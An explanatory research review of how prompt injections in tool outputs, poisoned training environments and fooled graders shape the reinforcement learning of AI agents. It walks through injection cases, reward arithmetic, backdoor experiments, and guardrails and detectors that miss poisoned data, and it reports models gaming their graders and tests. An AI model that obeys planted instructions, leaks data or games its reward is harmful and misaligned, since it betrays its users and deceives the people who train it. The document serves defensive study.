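# Untrusted tool outputs and retrieved documents in the reinforcement learning of AI agents

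## How agents learn from tool results, and why those results are a risk

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It calls tools, such as a search engine, a web browser or an email client, and reads what they return before it chooses its next step. Developers increasingly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and these web pages, emails, files and search results can contain false claims or instructions that someone planted to turn the agent against its user. If an agent reads such material during training, the way it responds can carry over into the finished model. Developers also plant attacks in training tasks so that the agent learns to treat whatever its tools return as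 data rather than as instructions.

### Agents, rollouts and rewards

Most agents run in a loop called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how the model repeatedly reasons about the state of the task, calls a tool with particular inputs, and reads the result. The model writes each tool call as text in a fixed format. Software outside the model runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the input the model has when it generates its next words. This result is the tool output, and it can be a web page, an email, a file, a list of search results or an image.

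A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including all its actions and tool outputs. The policy is the model's learned tendency to choose particular actions given what it has read. It gives each possible action *a* a probability π(*a* | *c*), where *c* is the context so far. The reward is the score that a rollout earns.

*DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such training process in detail. The agent answers factual questions by searching the live web, and it makes several independent rollouts for each question. In each rollout, it sends a query to a search engine, receives a list of perhaps ten results with titles, addresses and snippets, asks for some of the pages, and continues until it writes an answer. A separate reading agent goes through the long pages and passes on the relevant parts. The reward, given at the end, is −1 for an answer in the wrong format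 and otherwise between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the answer's words match those of a reference answer.

The training algorithm then compares the rollouts for each question. It adjusts the model so that actions in rollouts that scored better than the others (a positive "advantage") become more probable, and actions in those that scored worse become less probable. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) traces this principle to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The paper also explains that earlier reinforcement learning for language models scored a single response to a single prompt, whereas an agent acts many times, and each action brings back new observations from an environment that may also be changing. If the agent has live web access, some of the training input is text written by outsiders.

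Zheng and colleagues leave tool outputs out of the text that the model learns to produce, a step called masking. Their agent therefore does not learn to write like the pages it visits, but those pages still influence training. They remain part of the context *c*, and each update changes what the agent tends to do after reading similar text. A planted instruction can thus shape the policy even if the model never learns to reproduce it.

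### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection means slipping instructions into a model's input to take over its behaviour. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker writes in the user's or developer's message and tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as those in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no contact with the model and plants the instructions in content that it is likely to retrieve. They found that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page, even if the text was invisible to human visitors. From here on, "injection" on its own means the indirect kind.

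A user might ask an assistant to summarize the day's inbox, where one of the twenty emails is from a stranger and says the assistant must forward a certain file to an outside address. The user did not ask for this and may never notice if the assistant does it. Greshake and colleagues anticipated attacks on assistants that can both read and send email, and pointed out that such an assistant could also spread the injected instructions to other people, like a computer worm.

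The assistant may obey because of how it receives its input. Hofer and colleagues explain that software joins the system instructions, the user's request and the tool outputs into one sequence of text, in which only special markers show where each part begins. The model processes a command in an email through the same mechanisms as a command from its user. Because developers have trained it to follow instructions, it is likely to follow them wherever they come from.

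The agent cannot ignore everything written by outsiders, because it has to read the twentieth email to summarise it. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, make the same point about an agent that summarises product reviews. They add that a single web page often mixes the site's own text and buttons with reviews, forum posts and advertisements, and that the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts is often unclear. Emails can also be a legitimate source of new tasks, as when a user asks an agent to complete every action item in the incoming mail.

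Chow and colleagues address the problem through the agent's design instead of its training. Their agent writes its whole plan as a program before it sees any live page, so a page can supply values to the program but cannot add new steps. None of the injections in the WASP security benchmark succeeded against it, while 25.5% succeeded against an ordinary browser agent. The design cannot handle the action-item request, as they acknowledge, because the steps depend on what the emails contain. It also does not stop what they call outcome manipulation, in which the attacker corrupts the task's result without changing the task. For example, a seller might trick a shopping agent into buying a counterfeit. In the inbox, an email that gives a false deadline could make the summary wrong without containing any instructions.

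### Two routes into training

Agents can encounter untrusted content during training without the developer planning it. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compares research agents of similar size and finds that those trained with live web access consistently outperform those trained on static or simulated pages. This gives developers a good reason to train on live sites, where their agents read whatever site owners, commenters and advertisers have put there. Some developers isolate their agents instead. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a virtual world that mirrors the structure of the web but runs separately from it. Isolation keeps outsiders from changing pages during training, but it would not remove hostile text already present in the pages a developer collected, or in datasets and files from third parties. If an attacker deliberately plants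 content where agents gather training experience, and it affects the trained model, the attack is called environment poisoning.

The other route is for the developer to plant hostile text deliberately. *AdvSim2Real* (2026), for example, describes training web agents against injections in a simulated web. A developer who plants an injection knows where it is and what instructions it contains, and can therefore reward the agent for finishing the task without following them. The same text could arrive by the first route, but the scoring rule may then take no account of it.

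Both differ from an attack on a finished model. If the inbox assistant forwards the file during ordinary use, the harm to that user may be serious, but the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change, so the effect on the agent ends with the session. Greshake and colleagues noted an exception for applications with a memory, where a saved injection can return in later sessions, though someone can delete the memory. But a habit learned in training is in the weights, so it is present wherever the developer deploys the model.

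### Injections on the public web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), a blog post of 23 April, gives evidence that real web pages contain prompt injections. Google's researchers first searched for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. Most matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Gemini judge the intent of each passage and then reviewed the results by hand. The remaining passages included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, and malicious attempts to steal data or destroy files.

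The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute counts, so the rise could be from dozens of pages or thousands. The attacks were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. But the archive leaves out most social media, where Google says people have observed injections too.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had placed roughly 80% of these injections. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. More than half of those were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage, and over 4,000 were meant to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 were meant to extract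 data. Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models on pages with injections. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that read the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

Later reports give mixed evidence about injections on the web. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files that websites publish specifically for language models. Plugins and site-building software produced about two thirds of them from templates. The analysis counts 102 files with promotional instructions and only four with genuine classic injections, all apparently written by technical people making a point. But Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push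 agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Injections can also appear outside the page. According to IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, Signals Corps examined 217 million server responses and found nearly 8,000 sites that address AI systems in HTTP headers, which are technical fields sent with a page that browsers do not normally display. Only some of these were attempts at manipulation.

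At the rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured, an agent that opened a million random pages in training would find injections in about eight, and most of those would be pranks or defences against scraping. Chance encounters therefore look like a small part of the risk for now. But agents follow search results rather than opening pages at random, and Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can use search engine optimisation to push a hostile page up the rankings. The measured rate also leaves out pages that make false claims but contain no instructions.

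### How researchers measure resistance

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that many later studies use. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. The injections are placed where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After each run, a program checks the state of the simulated world to see whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) used a later version with 949 cases.

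Three measures recur in this research. The first is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves the goal. In the inbox example, the attack succeeds if the assistant forwards the file. The rate depends heavily on the attack used. Chen and colleagues tried six standard attack templates on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and found rates from 0.5% to 23.6% on the same tasks. AgentDojo therefore also allows a stricter count, in which the attacker succeeds in a case if any of several attacks works. A low rate can also reflect a model's limited ability. Among 2024 models, Debenedetti and colleagues found the more capable ones easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried.

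Task success under attack is the share of tasks that the agent still completes correctly when hostile content is present. In the original AgentDojo tests, most models' task success fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. Definitions differ on whether a task can count as a success when the attack also succeeds. If the assistant writes a good summary but also forwards the file, Debenedetti and colleagues count the task as a failure, because they require that the attack cause no side effects. Chen and colleagues report task completion separately from the attack, so the same run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

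Over-refusal means refusing or abandoning a legitimate task because it looks suspicious. An assistant that stops at the twentieth email and returns no summary has blocked the attack but still failed its user. Measuring task success under attack catches that failure, but detecting an assistant that refuses to process harmless mail requires tests without any attack. The test is harder when tool outputs include harmless instructions from third parties. *StepGuard* (2026) uses the AgentDyn benchmark, which includes helpful instructions of this kind in settings such as shopping and the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent that learned to ignore every instruction in its tool outputs could have an attack success rate of zero and still fail many of those tasks.

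## How reward decides what an agent learns from an injected instruction

How the developer scores the rollouts largely determines whether an agent that reads an injection during training becomes more resistant, becomes more obedient or stays the same. The arithmetic is simple for the inbox assistant, which has to summarise twenty emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward a file to an outside address.

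### The group-relative advantage

Many recent experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, credit to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. It judges each attempt against the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, write the advantage of attempt *i* as

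*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where *r*ᵢ is the reward of that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) cover the whole group. Each attempt has only one advantage, which applies to everything the model wrote in it. If the assistant writes a good summary and also forwards the file, training pushes both actions in the same direction.

### Eight attempts at the inbox task

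Suppose the assistant makes eight attempts, obeying the injection in four and ignoring it in four. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0. These numbers are made up to show the mechanism.

If the developer scores only the summary, and all eight summaries get the same high score, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The update therefore neither encourages nor discourages forwarding the file, which the assistant did four times. This suits an attacker who wants to steal data, because the assistant can forward a file without making the summary worse.

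Obedience has a cost when it gets in the way of the task. Suppose only one of the four obedient attempts still produces a summary, perhaps because the others ran out of steps, while all four attempts that ignored the email finish. Five rewards of 1 and three of 0 have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so each success has an advantage of +0.775 and each failure −1.291. The obedient attempts average −0.775. Training therefore discourages forwarding, even though the developer never scored security. But this protection is accidental and covers only injections that disrupt the task. It is also noisy, because the one obedient attempt that finished has a positive advantage, which reinforces its forwarding as well. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation. The values are then +0.725 and −1.208, with the same signs.)

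The signs reverse if the injected text offers a shortcut to reward. Suppose the email also gives the location of the reference summary that the scoring program uses. All four obedient attempts copy it and score 1, while only one of the others scores 1 without copying. The obedient attempts then average +0.775 and the others −0.775, so training teaches the assistant to follow instructions in emails.

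*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives some evidence that models take such shortcuts when text points them out. Its tasks are arithmetic puzzles that the model can also pass by rewriting the test program. When the training prompts described this loophole, two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters exploited it in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed the description at test time, the cheating almost disappeared. This shows that training can tie a behaviour to the presence of a particular text, but the experiment only put that text in the prompt and didn't test whether a web page or other tool output would have the same effect.

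Shortcuts are most dangerous on hard tasks. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, whereas if seven succeed, each gets only +0.38. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports this effect in a small model trained on maths problems with a language model as the only grader. With the graders that proved vulnerable, a rewarded answer early in training had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The model learned to exploit its grader only on the hard problems.

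A developer can avoid these accidents by scoring security and the task together. In the example, an attempt could earn 1 only if it finishes the summary without forwarding the file. If all four attempts that ignored the email finish the summary, each gets an advantage of +1, and the attempts that obeyed the email each get −1. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a goal of this kind used at OpenAI, which rewards the defending model for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

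Scoring resistance alone would be simpler, but the assistant could then learn to over-refuse by abandoning any inbox with a strange email in it. Suppose two of the four attempts that ignored the email finish the summary, and the other two stop as soon as they see something suspicious. All four score 1 and have an advantage of +1, so the reward doesn't favor finishing over quitting. If the developer also requires a finished summary, the two attempts that finish have an advantage of +1.73, and the two that quit have −0.58, the same as the attempts that obeyed the email.

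*AdvSim2Real* uses a compromise in which a successful attempt scores +1, a failed attempt that avoided the attacker's action scores 0 by default, and a failed attempt that carried it out scores −1. In the inbox example, these scores would give finishing an advantage of +1.51, quitting +0.30 and obeying −0.90. Quitting is still slightly encouraged because half the attempts obey, which pulls the average score below 0. Once most attempts finish the task, quitting scores below the average and training discourages it. Developers can also include harmless tasks that look suspicious, so that an agent loses reward for refusing them.

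### Why constant obedience teaches nothing

An agent that obeys the injection in all eight attempts scores 0 every time under the combined rule. The mean is also 0, so every advantage is zero. The agent that most needs correction therefore gets none from this task, however severe the penalty for obeying. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and here the agent did not resist the injection in any attempt.

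Groups with identical rewards are common even without attacks. In one recorded update of the web agent in *AdvSim2Real*, before its training included injections, 178 of 300 groups had identical rewards and thus zero advantage. Some of these tasks may have been too easy and others too hard.

Rare resistance also takes many attempts to find. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure as 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1, where *p* is the probability of success. An agent that resists half the time needs three attempts on average, while one that resists 1% of the time needs about 100. If the second agent's attempts were sampled in groups of eight, only about 8% of the groups would contain any resistance.

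*DAPO* (2025) describes a way to make every group in a batch contribute to the update, which is to sample extra tasks and discard those the model always or never solves until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. But this would discard tasks where the injection always works, because the model never solves them. The developer would first have to produce some resistance another way, for instance with weaker attacks or written examples of the right behaviour. Lyu and colleagues show that examples can introduce a behaviour for reinforcement learning to amplify, although they used them to plant bad habits. Their model almost never produced the tricks they wanted to study, so for most runs they replaced about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples with such tricks. Reinforcement learning then amplified some of them. In six further runs, replacing 3% to 3.8% of the examples was enough.

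### What loss masking leaves in place

Masked tool text still influences training because it stays in the agent's context, and the formula for the update shows where it enters. Jin and colleagues give every token, a word or piece of a word, an indicator *I*. It is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the search engine returned it. In simplified form, the training signal from attempt *i* is the sum over all tokens *t* of

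*I*(*y*ₜ) × *A*ᵢ × log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

where *x* is the user's question and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is everything that came before the token, including retrieved pages. The full method also limits how far each update can move the model.

The stranger's email in the inbox has an indicator of 0, and the command that forwards the file has an indicator of 1. The model computes the command's probability from a context that contains the email, so if the attempt has a positive advantage, the update makes forwarding more probable after a similar email.

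Developers mask tool text to improve training, not for security. *ZeroSearch* (2025) compared training with and without masking on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which averaged 36.07 across seven question-answering benchmarks with masking and 34.53 without. Masking does not cover tool text that the agent quotes. If the assistant copies a sentence from the hostile email into its reasoning or answer, the copied words count as its own output, and a positive advantage reinforces them.

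### Hostile text that reaches the grader

All of this assumes that the rewards are correct. A program can check whether a file left the outbox, but it cannot easily judge a summary, so developers often have another language model grade it. If that model reads the hostile content, the attacker can also influence training through the reward.

The grader may see untrusted content directly or through the agent's answer. In *AdvSim2Real*, the judge reads the same untrusted pages as the agent. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, found the second route in WebArena, a benchmark that uses simulated websites. For two types of check, WebArena inserts the agent's final answer into the grader's prompt without separating it from the grading instructions, so an answer written as guidance to the grader can change the verdict. The audit's example is an answer written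 for this purpose, but an agent that quoted a hostile page would also put the page's text into the grader's prompt.

The effect of a fooled grader depends on which attempts it rewards. If the email leads the grader to pass all eight attempts, the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing. If the email leads the grader to treat forwarding the file as part of the job, the four obedient attempts score 1 and the other four score 0. Their advantages are then +1 and −1 respectively, the opposite of what the developer intended.

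Some evidence suggests that page text can affect verdicts in this way. *AdvSim2Real* compared runs with and without an attack. In 13.4% of the cases where the verdict changed from success to failure, the agent had taken identical actions and only its final message differed, for example because it repeated a notice that its submission had been blocked. Some of these verdicts may be fair, since a false report to the user is a fault. The judge also made mistakes without being attacked. On one task, it accepted all six attempts although their totals were wrong, which left no difference in reward to learn from. The experiments did not include a deliberate attack on the judge.

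In several other experiments, a model trained against a grader it could fool, although here the model wrote the deceptive text itself. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a run that collapsed because the grader, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, kept rewarding opening phrases with no solution after them. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers trained a maths model with a small grader fine-tuned to check answers. After about 450 iterations the reward surged, while scores from GPT-4o, used as an independent check, fell steeply towards the end. The model had learned to produce single symbols and long strings of gibberish, which the grader accepted. Fine-tuning had made the grader better at judging ordinary answers, so its accuracy on those did not reveal this weakness.

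Lyu and colleagues studied which of a grader's weaknesses a model finds first. Their 14 types of deceptive answer included instructions to the grader and fake verdicts. The model learned to exploit the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven graders. To predict which type the model would adopt first, they multiplied how often it produced each type before training by how often the grader accepted it. The type with the highest product came first in all 12 runs, whereas the type the grader accepted most often came first in only six.

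This result matters for injections because a model rarely invents such tricks by itself. Before Lyu and colleagues planted them, only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 types. A hostile page could supply the tricks, since an agent that would almost never address its grader unprompted might still copy text that does. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, and their model used no tools. Their account suggests checking both how often an agent repeats hostile text and how easily that text misleads the grader.

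The choice of grader makes a large difference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested answers containing a planted verdict, which fooled one maths model with 7 billion parameters in 35.2% of cases and a general model with 72 billion in none. Large graders can still be fooled, though. The grader that rewarded empty phrases in the collapsed run was also a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Graders from the xVerify family, which give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning, resisted almost every trick. In a training run with one of them, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the independent check. These tests used maths answers, which are much shorter than an agent's record of twenty emails.

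### A backdoor planted through reward

Guo and colleagues measured how far skewed reward can change a model even when the grader works as designed. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer to a maths, science or coding problem. They tried to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the model's input. They added 200 poisoned prompts to the training data, about 2% of the total, and left the checking program unchanged. Harmful responses to these prompts earned reward, and refusals lost it.

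The main tests covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With the trigger present, their safety performance fell by an average of 73%. Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths gave harmful responses 67.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% after training on clean data alone. Without the trigger, the two versions had nearly the same safety scores (33.2 and 33.5) and solved maths problems about equally well, so a developer who ran only ordinary tests would have had little reason to suspect anything.

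As harmful responses became more common during training, the spread of rewards on the poisoned prompts shrank. This is expected from the advantage formula, since more similar attempts earn more similar rewards. The behaviour also spread beyond the training tasks. On two benchmarks of harmful agent tasks and risky code, a 3-billion-parameter model with the backdoor produced harmful results in 81.9% of cases, compared with 38.9% when Guo and colleagues planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning on 200 examples instead. Existing defences reduced the attack's success by only about 10% on average, although Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their long trigger is easier to detect than a short one.

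The experiment poisoned the training prompts, not tool outputs. An attacker would need to get the poisoned prompts into a dataset that the developer uses, and a hostile email or web page gives no such control over the task or its scoring. The experiment is evidence that a small number of tasks that reward the wrong behaviour can teach a model to behave badly when a trigger appears. It does not show whether text in a tool output could create the same conditions, or whether the backdoor would survive later reinforcement learning on clean tasks.

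## Poisoned environments that plant lasting behaviour

Text in a tool output can plant a backdoor if one agent obeys it and a developer then trains another agent to imitate the first. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *Malice in Agentland* and coined the term "environment poisoning" for it. The attack exploits a common way to train agents without paying people to demonstrate tasks. A developer records how a strong "teacher" model uses websites or tools, then fine-tunes a smaller "student" model on the records.

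Suppose the teacher is the inbox assistant, and it forwards the file when it reads the stranger's email. If the summary is good, the run may pass the developer's quality checks and become an example for the student to copy. The student then learns to forward files when it reads such an email, even though the attacker never had access to the training data.

The experiment poisons the imitation stage, which comes before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that an agent would pick up the same habit from hostile pages during reinforcement learning itself. The result still matters because developers often start reinforcement learning from a model trained by imitation, which may carry a backdoor from that stage.

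### What the attacker must control

Boisvert and colleagues compared three threat models, or sets of assumptions about what an attacker can do. In direct data poisoning, the attacker poses as a data supplier and adds altered runs to a dataset the developer uses for fine-tuning. Each altered run pairs a trigger, such as a harmless-looking notice in a customer's record, with a harmful tool call.

An attacker can backdoor a base model by training it to take a particular action in response to a trigger, then publish the model for others to build on. The security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear made a freely downloadable model write vulnerable code with ten training examples, in about an hour and for under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

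Environment poisoning requires the least access. The attacker controls only a web page, tool or online service that the teacher happens to use, and plants an injection there. The backdoor activates later if the student encounters the trigger again, for example on the same page.

In all three cases, the attacker also has to know how the agent receives information and which actions it can take, because a tool call in the wrong format would fail. The attacker does not need the model's weights or the details of the training run.

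### How the experiments worked

The tool-use experiments used τ-Bench (tau-Bench), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers by looking up and changing their records. For environment poisoning, the attacker controlled one tool and used its output to instruct the teacher to send the customer's personal details to an outside server. The training set included about 4,000 samples from the retail setting, 200 of which (5%) contained the harmful action. The student was a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, tested on 115 other retail tasks.

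In the web experiments, explorer agents built on Llama 3.1 70B browsed WebArena's simulated sites, which contained hidden instructions to report the agent's goal to an outside address. A second agent labelled each stretch of browsing with a task that would explain it, and a third kept only the stretches that fitted their labels well. Of the roughly 54,000 remaining samples, 1,242 (2.3%) were poisoned. The student, Llama 3.1 8B, then attempted 165 tasks.

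Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the student sent data to the attacker's server. They measured task success separately, because a backdoor is hard to notice when the agent still seems to do its job.

| Threat model | Attack success, τ-Bench | Attack success, WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Direct data poisoning | 99.7% (5% of samples poisoned) | 99.1% (1% poisoned) |
| Backdoored base model, after clean fine-tuning | over 90% | 100% |
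| Environment poisoning | 100% (5% poisoned) | 91.7% (2.3% poisoned) |

The students from the poisoned environments also became better agents, with task success rising from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena. Fine-tuning the same τ-Bench student on clean runs alone gave 41.7%, so the poison did not visibly reduce task success there. The directly poisoned τ-Bench student reached only 35.4%, but a developer would need to compare it with a clean version to notice the difference.

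In the environment experiments, the trigger was the same injected text that had fooled the teacher. The student was already somewhat open to it, obeying the text in 17% of tasks on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena before fine-tuning, but training on the poisoned runs made it much more obedient. Some of the rise might come from learning to use tools in general, since the researchers compared the student with its untrained version, not with one fine-tuned on clean runs. They also did not test injections with different wording, so the results show only that the student learned to obey a particular text, not tool outputs in general.

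Further tests with direct poisoning showed the attack's limits. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned samples had no effect and 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, but 100 produced 97.1%. On WebArena, the effect first appeared at 225 samples. At a 5% poisoning rate, a trigger made of natural prose worked in 98.2% of web tasks, compared with 8.4% for a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length. When the backdoor sent the agent to another website instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded in 69% of tasks, but task success fell to 5%, a drop that would be much easier to notice.

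### What later training removes

A backdoor can survive further training on clean data. Boisvert and colleagues heavily poisoned models and then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean samples. On τ-Bench, the attack success rate stayed above 90%, although this training was fairly gentle. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a tenth of the one used to plant the backdoor, and only 70 of the clean samples came from the airline setting in which the researchers tested the model. On WebArena, the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, and the attack still succeeded every time.

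Coding agents lost much more of the backdoor in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The backdoored models initially carried out the harmful command in every test. After 3,000 updates on clean, successful runs, attack success fell to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. The two results are not directly comparable, because Zhan and colleagues scored only the agent's next action after the trigger, whereas Boisvert and colleagues scored whole tasks. But together they suggest that the amount and kind of clean training matter, and that developers cannot count on clean training to remove a backdoor completely.

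Reinforcement learning removed almost none of the planted behaviour in either study. Boisvert and colleagues trained a τ-Bench model with a 5% poisoning rate using GRPO on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding only task completion. Task success rose from 35.4% to about 45%, while attack success stayed between 99.6% and 99.7%. The starting model's scores match those of the directly poisoned student, so this experiment apparently did not test the environment-poisoned one.

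They attribute the result to the reward, which ignored harmful side actions. But the training tasks also never contained the trigger, so even a reward that penalised leaks would probably have had no leaks to penalise. The experiment does not show what would happen if the trigger appeared during reinforcement learning and the developer also scored security.

Zhan and colleagues found the same pattern when they followed their clean fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Attack success was practically unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8% in the three models. In a variant with the trigger early in the task, it rose from 6% to 12% in the largest model, but with 100 test cases the increase could be partly chance. They also showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to last longer. With such preparation, 74% of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded after fine-tuning, and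 76% after reinforcement learning.

A backdoor planted during pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge collection of text, can even survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They then turned the models into command-line agents through three unpoisoned training stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and GRPO.

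The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 92.0% of the test prompts after the first of these stages and 92.7% after the last. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which can appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant, the rate after the last stage was only 10.5%. These rates count a prompt as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt can be much lower. On ordinary prompts, the agents almost never produced the command, and their general abilities matched those of models trained without poison.

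None of these experiments poisoned the agent's environment during reinforcement learning, although Guo and colleagues poisoned the training prompts at that stage. The closest evidence comes from robotics, where a hostile simulator planted a backdoor during reinforcement learning without seeing or changing the rewards (*Beware Untrusted Simulators*, 2026). The attack was at least as effective as earlier ones that could change the rewards. However, a simulator controls everything the robot experiences in training, while the author of a web page controls only a small part of what a language agent reads.

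### Why screening can miss the poison

If later training cannot reliably remove a backdoor, the developer can try to filter the data before training. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which are trained to flag harmful content, on the samples from the poisoned environments. The table gives the share of poisoned samples each model caught and the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

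| Guardrail model | WebArena: caught / false alarms | τ-Bench: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% |

AprielGuard was useful on web data, but would still have left more than 370 poisoned samples. Direct poisoning first had an effect at 225 samples, though nobody trained a student on the filtered data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard mostly reacted to addresses and card numbers, which are common in ordinary customer-service records. None of the four filters caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned data, which contained no injection.

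Guardrails that monitored the finished agent also did little to stop the attacks. Granite Guardian and another system, LlamaFirewall, could stop a task if they detected something suspicious, but the τ-Bench attack still succeeded every time. On WebArena, LlamaFirewall lowered the attack success rate from 91.7% to 84.6%, and Granite Guardian did not lower it.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried Watch the Weights, a detector that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model. In tests on the backdoored base models, it caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and every harmless WebArena task. The detector needs examples of normal behaviour for comparison, and the available examples differed too much from the test tasks for it to separate attacks from ordinary work.

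A developer could instead set aside a suspicious batch of data, train a test model on it, and see whether the model misbehaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this check can fail. The researchers told a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to answer in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time, but never answered anyone else in German.

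The explanation they propose is that the poisoned examples always contain both the task and the trigger, so training cannot tell which of them goes with the behaviour. It attributes the behaviour mainly to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and little of it carries over to ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone does not call for the behaviour, which leaves the trigger. In their simplified model, the share of the behaviour that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

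*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qk*))

where *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *k* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76.

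The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a student model on examples of a model gaming its tests under a system prompt that asked it to. When trained only on these examples, the student gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, not much more than the 4.3% of an untrained model. The rate rose to 15.7% when four fifths of the training set was clean answers to similar tasks. Adding clean maths problems instead did not cause this increase.

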